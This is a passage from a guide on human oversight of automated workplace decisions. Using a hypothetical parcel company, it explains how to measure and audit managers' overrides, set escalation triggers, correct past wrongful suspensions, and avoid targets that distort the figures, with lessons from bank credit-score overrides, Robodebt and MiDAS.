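The parcel company could keep two sets of records. The case file would name the manager and the driver, and only they and the people handling an appeal could open it. The data for improving the system would use codes instead of names, and the company would agree not to use it for pay or discipline. The driver needs the reasons for his suspension and the evidence behind it, but not how long the manager spent on every other case that month.

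Airlines have a stronger safeguard. Many analyse data from ordinary flights to find risky patterns, such as landings that are too fast. In US programmes, analysts normally don't see the pilots' names. A *gatekeeper*, often from the pilots' union, can identify a crew and ask them privately what happened. The parcel company could give this role to an elected staff representative, who would ask a manager why she had confirmed an unusual group of flags.

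Replacing names with codes doesn't protect the only manager at a depot, because everyone knows who M07 is. The restriction on how the company uses the data then matters more than the code. The company can agree on that restriction with staff or their union before turning on the log. Once Article 26 applies, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, which would be a natural time to agree on it.

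The company can't rule out discipline completely. A manager who takes bribes to reject flags should not be protected just because the evidence is in a log kept for learning. The exception should cover deliberate misconduct, not honest mistakes, and someone outside the manager's depot should decide when it applies.

Permanent logs create another privacy problem. A company may want a log that nobody can alter, so that it can't rewrite the record of a bad decision, but data protection law may require it to delete personal information. Shahid and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive material outside the permanent log and storing only a reference to it and a *hash*, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Altering the file changes its hash, so the company could check that a driver's photograph of the closed road was the one he sent, and still delete the photograph when it no longer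 needed it.

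## Acting on the records

Records of overrides, stops and failed handoffs are useful only if somebody uses them to correct the system, the way people review it, or past decisions. Many companies will look first at the override rate because it is easy to calculate, but it is hard to interpret. If managers reject 3% of the system's flags, the flags may be good, or the managers may not be reading them. If they reject 40%, the system may be bad, or the managers may distrust it so much that they reject good flags too.

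### Two depots with the same override rate

To tell these explanations apart, a company needs to know what share of the overrides were right and what share of the system's errors the reviewers caught. To find out, someone has to check cases afterwards with better evidence than the reviewer had, including cases where the reviewer accepted the system's output.

Suppose the parcel company divides its 400 monthly flags equally between a hilltop depot and a riverside depot. When a depot's manager accepts a flag, the driver gets a warning or a suspension. Each manager overrides 12 flags, and an auditor finds that 11 of each manager's overrides were right. The auditor then checks every flag the managers accepted.

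| | Hilltop depot | Riverside depot |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 200 | 200 |
| Overrides | 12 | 12 |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 92% (11 of 12) | 92% (11 of 12) |
| Errors found among accepted flags | 1 | 17 |
| All the system's errors | 12 | 28 |
| Share of errors caught | 92% (11 of 12) | 39% (11 of 28) |

The system makes more than twice as many mistakes at the riverside depot as at the other depot, perhaps because roads near the river often close. The riverside manager also misses most of these mistakes. Figures for the whole company would hide both problems, because the two managers together caught 22 of 40 mistakes, or 55%.

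The share of errors caught isn't enough by itself. A hilltop manager who rejected all 200 flags would catch every error, but only 6% of her overrides would be right, and drivers who really were stealing parcels would continue. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes the most demanding form of oversight as people correcting wrong outputs and leaving right ones alone, well enough that they and the system together do better than either would separately.

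At 20 minutes a case, checking the 188 accepted flags takes about 63 hours per depot. Checking a random quarter of them takes about 16 hours, but the results are much less certain. At the riverside depot, the auditor would find about four errors in 47 cases, so the manager might have caught anything from 24% to 61% of the errors. At the hilltop depot, she would probably find none, but that could also happen if the manager had caught only half the errors. After four months of samples, the ranges would be about 30% to 50% for the riverside depot and at least 70% for the hilltop depot, so they would no longer overlap. Planting errors gives a quicker answer, but only about the kinds of error the company thought to plant.

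Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest, but haven't measured, that automation bias can grow over months of good results because serious failures are too rare to correct it. If the override rate halves after a software update, the company should check that managers still catch the same share of errors before concluding that the update improved the system.

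### How banks follow up overrides

Banks have tracked overrides of credit scores for decades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, describes the practice in *Credit Card Lending* (2021), a handbook for its examiners. A bank sets a cutoff score for applicants. In a *high-side override*, the bank refuses an applicant who reached the cutoff. In a *low-side override*, it approves an applicant who scored below it, for example because she has savings that are not part of the score.

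Banks typically track overrides by reason, sales channel, score band and the analyst who approved the loan. They generally limit both kinds of override, then check how the loans perform. The handbook suggests comparing low-side loans with loans just above the cutoff. If lenders choose their exceptions well, people approved just below the cutoff should repay better than people who barely passed. In the handbook's illustrative figures, 8% of loans with scores of 625 to 649 went bad, compared with 5% of those with scores of 650 to 674. If the cutoff was 650, as the pattern of approvals suggests, the lenders' judgement added little.

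The parcel company could do something similar by checking whether the drivers its managers spared from suspension went on to miss deliveries without good reason. But this kind of follow-up can only check decisions made in the person's favour. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a parcel company doesn't learn that a suspended driver was innocent unless somebody looks into his case.

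The OCC also warns that excessive overrides may indicate illegal discrimination, since a lender can make exceptions for people like himself. But overrides can make decisions fairer. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied the Allegheny County call screeners. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the rates for Black and white children, and the staff's decisions reduced it to 9%. A company should therefore compare how different groups fare before and after overrides, and not assume that the system or its staff is fairer.

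American supervisors now say much less about overrides than they used to. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the OCC told bank managers to review how overrides performed and listed excessive overrides among the bad practices its examiners had seen. It withdrew that guidance in April 2026, along with broader 2011 guidance on models, in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The replacement is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other regulators. It covers conventional scoring models but excludes generative AI and agents, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the guidance no longer discusses override analysis in detail. It still recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes.

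The credit card handbook apparently remains in use, although it refers readers to guidance that no longer applies. None of the bulletins the OCC (2026) had listed by 2 December announces the handbook's withdrawal. A newer OCC booklet, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, discusses exceptions to a bank's lending policy, which are as hard to interpret as overrides. Many exceptions can mean that the bank is taking too much risk or that its policy is too strict, while having none can mean that the policy is too loose or vague.

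In November 2026 the regulator also issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining how banks use AI. The title is the US administration's term for the technology. The framework covers credit decisions, and its contents list (OCC, 2026) includes human controls, performance monitoring and internal audit. It does not set supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The 2021 handbook has more practical detail for a company in another industry that wants a model to copy.

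### Who reads the figures, and what makes them act

At the parcel company, one named person should be responsible for the flagging system and read the confirmed errors every week, grouped by cause. Once a month, that person should meet an engineer, managers from both depots and an elected drivers' representative to review the audit results, appeals, stops and failed handoffs. The directors can see a summary each quarter. Banks produce their own reports on scoring models every one to three months, depending on volume and risk.

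Stops and handoffs need different figures from overrides. For each stop, the group should check how long the halt took after the first sign of trouble and whether the fallback worked. For handoffs, it should check how many customers got what they needed, especially those with urgent problems.

The group also needs to know what else changed. Banks keep a dated list of events that could affect their scores, such as new cutoffs, marketing campaigns and economic shifts. The parcel company's list would include floods, software updates and changes of manager.

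Two voluntary frameworks cover parts of this routine. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends that organisations assign responsibility for deactivating systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use, and that plans for monitoring systems cover appeals and overrides. *ISO/IEC 42001* (2023), an international standard for managing AI, requires internal audits and regular reviews by top management. A certificate for meeting the ISO standard shows that an organisation has a process, but doesn't show how many errors its reviewers catch.

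Neither framework includes a limit on errors, so the company has to choose its own triggers for action. It should choose them before it needs them, because managers who depend on a system can usually find a reason to dismiss one month's figures.

| What the company finds | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong decision with no wider cause | Corrects it and its consequences | The reviewer |
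| Three wrong decisions with the same cause | Fixes the cause within two weeks and searches for other cases | The system's owner |
| A depot catches fewer than 80% of errors | Investigates within a week; a second manager checks every suspension in the meantime | The system's owner |
| More than five wrongful suspensions a month despite those checks | Stops using the flags for discipline | A director with no delivery targets |
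| A court, tribunal or regulator rejects the rule itself | Stops applying the rule that day and re-examines past cases | The same director |

A catch rate below 80% should trigger an investigation rather than an automatic suspension of the system, because a good manager will sometimes fall below it by chance. If the hilltop manager catches 92% of errors on average and faces 12 a month, she will miss three or more, and so fall below 80%, in about one month out of 15. A single grave event, such as the routing agent sending a van into a river, is enough reason for someone to suspend the agent that day.

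An opinion article in IPS Journal, a European politics magazine, argues that every AI-assisted employment process needs a named person who can pause it when errors form a pattern. It cites a 2020 ruling in which a Bologna court found that the delivery platform Deliveroo's ranking of riders was discriminatory. Riders who cancelled a booked session too late could lose their place in the ranking, and with it access to the best shifts, even if they were ill or on strike. Restoring one rider's place would not have helped the next rider who fell ill, so the platform needed someone who could suspend the cancellation rule.

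Once the parcel company has suspended the flagging system, only the director who suspended it should be able to switch it back on, and she should not have to rely on the word of the engineer who repaired it. A suitable adviser would be someone who can provide what the Federal Reserve's guidance calls "effective challenge", with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed.

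That person can run the repaired system on old cases. It should no longer flag the drivers stuck behind the flooded bridge, but it should still flag drivers whose suspensions were upheld on review. The company could then run it for a month without acting on its flags and compare the flags with what supervisors found without it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for more than two and a half years after a tribunal member first ruled against its method. The government calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income, which had no proper legal basis, as "Making human review able to change the outcome" described.

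In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that the government could not establish a debt this way. He made several similar rulings that year. The department accepted the results for the people concerned, did not appeal, and went on sending debt notices to others. The tribunal did not publish decisions like Carney's, so most people with the same kind of debt had no way to know about them. An appeal would have taken the question to a level of the tribunal that published its decisions.

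In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government recalculated it as zero before the court could rule on the method. Another woman, Deanna Amato, continued with her own case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It stopped relying on averaging alone that month, about 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

In 2020 the government promised to repay A$721 million. The Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission later recommended a system for spotting tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues and alerting senior officials to them.

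The people who appealed to Carney had an independent reviewer who understood the problem and could cancel their debts. But nobody who could end the scheme had to act on his reasons. Giving in to each strong challenge also protected the method, because the person with the best case then had nothing left to dispute.

A company can do the same without intending to. If the parcel company quickly refunds every customer who threatens to sue, no court will examine its refund rule. Its reviewers should therefore record whether a successful challenge showed that a fact was wrong or that the rule was wrong. Every finding against the rule should reach the director who can suspend it within a day. If the company thinks the finding is mistaken, it should seek a ruling that settles the question for everyone, and stop applying the rule to new cases until it has one.

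### Correcting everyone affected

Stopping a faulty rule protects people in future, but the company still has obligations to those it has already harmed. It should look for them instead of inviting them to apply, because many don't know that anything went wrong, and the company knows who they are or can find out. *ISO/IEC 42001* partly supports this by requiring an organisation that finds a failure to determine whether similar ones exist. Abiri also recommends a public log of rule changes, which would help people work out whether an old decision was affected.

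Re-examining past decisions can uncover many mistakes. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. The state later reviewed the fraud findings and reported in 2017 that 85% of the roughly 40,000 made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which a person had played some part. Human involvement was associated with a much lower error rate, though the cases may have differed in other ways. Many of the findings involving a person were still wrong, so a company shouldn't leave decisions out of a re-examination just because a member of staff approved them.

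The parcel company should re-examine suspensions going back to when the fault began, which may be long before anyone noticed it. The drivers' app never had a code for a closed road, so the company may have wrongly suspended drivers ever since it introduced the flagging system. Suppose that was two years ago and managers have suspended 100 drivers a month. Reviewing all 2,400 suspensions at 20 minutes each would take 800 hours, or about half a year's work for one person.

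The company can narrow its search for wrongful suspensions by looking for signs of what caused them. If several drivers failed to deliver to neighbouring addresses on the same day, a road was probably closed. Suppose 300 suspensions fit that pattern and reviewing them takes 100 hours. The company can then check a random sample of the other 2,100 to see whether the search missed many wrongful suspensions. If it did, the company has to widen the search. An estimate that 5% of the remaining suspensions were wrong would be enough to judge the system, but about 105 drivers would still be without their pay or a clean record.

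Sometimes the evidence will be gone because the company deleted its van locations after six months or the driver no longer remembers the day. The company should then decide in the driver's favour, since it made the rule and chose how long to keep the records. It also has to trace later consequences, because a driver dismissed for a third suspension may have a claim to get his job back if the first was wrong.

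### What workers, auditors and the public see

The drivers' representatives should get the monthly figures for each depot, the main causes of error, the dates of any stops and restarts, and the progress of any re-examination. A representative who sees that the riverside manager caught only 39% of errors can tell suspended drivers that an appeal is worth making. Representatives should also be able to ask for an audit of a particular kind of case, because drivers may notice a pattern before the company does.

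Internal auditors need access to whole case files, but they don't have to repeat every review. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, internal auditors judge whether a bank's controls on its models are rigorous and effective. At the parcel company, an auditor could pick several times when a trigger was met and check whether anybody acted in time. She should report to the directors, not to the system's owner, because she is checking the owner's work.

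Few organisations publish enough for outsiders to judge their human review. UK government departments publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. These records describe what staff do with a tool's output and how people can appeal. But the template has no questions about how often staff override the tool or how many of its errors they catch, so readers may not learn whether the review works, even when a civil servant reviews every case.

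The parcel company could publish a page each year with the number of decisions, the override rate, the estimated share of errors caught, and the faults it found and corrected. These figures wouldn't help a dishonest driver stay just below a flagging threshold, as publishing every detail of the rules might. A more serious problem is that a company that looks hard for errors will appear worse than one that doesn't. The parcel company should therefore also publish the size of its audit, so that readers can distinguish a company that checked 2,000 cases and found 100 errors from one that checked 20 and found none.

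### Targets that distort the figures

Once managers know that the company watches a figure, they may change how they work to improve it. A strict limit on overrides can force them to accept wrong flags. With a limit of 5%, the riverside manager could reject only 10 of her 200 flags. Since 28 were wrong, she would have to let at least 18 wrong ones through. A minimum can force managers to reject correct flags. If the company required managers to override 10% of flags to prove they were alert, the hilltop manager would have to reject 20. Only 12 were wrong, so at least eight of her overrides would be mistakes.

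Banks' limits on overrides make more sense as a signal to investigate, and the parcel company should treat any limit it sets the same way. If a manager exceeds the limit, the company should discuss the flags with them rather than reprimand them.

Bonuses for accuracy have their own problems. Managers rewarded for the share of errors they catch can do well by rejecting everything doubtful, while those rewarded for the share of their overrides that were right can do well by rejecting only the most glaring mistakes. The company could reward both, but managers would then have a reason to argue with the auditor over every case. It is probably better to use the figures to decide where managers need more time, better evidence or a different system.

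Paying staff for output can undo all of this. The OCC warns that lenders whose bonuses depend only on loan volume may compromise on quality to meet their goals. A dispatcher whose bonus depends on deliveries per hour has a similar reason to leave a doubtful routing agent running.

Companies can also penalise stops without meaning to. If a half-hour stop costs £900 and the company charges the depot that called it, its manager will look less efficient than a colleague who took the risk and had nothing go wrong. The company should charge stops to a central budget and leave the lost time out of the depot's performance figures. It should also avoid giving prizes for long periods without a stop. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has warned that rewarding workers for periods without injuries can discourage them from reporting injuries.

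If a depot has gone a year without stopping a system, the monthly group should ask whether anything happened that should have led to a stop. It can look for near misses in the drivers' reports and the vans' locations, and ask the dispatcher about them. If she says she thought of stopping the agent but didn't want to explain the late deliveries, then before the next flood the company needs to change how it treats stops.
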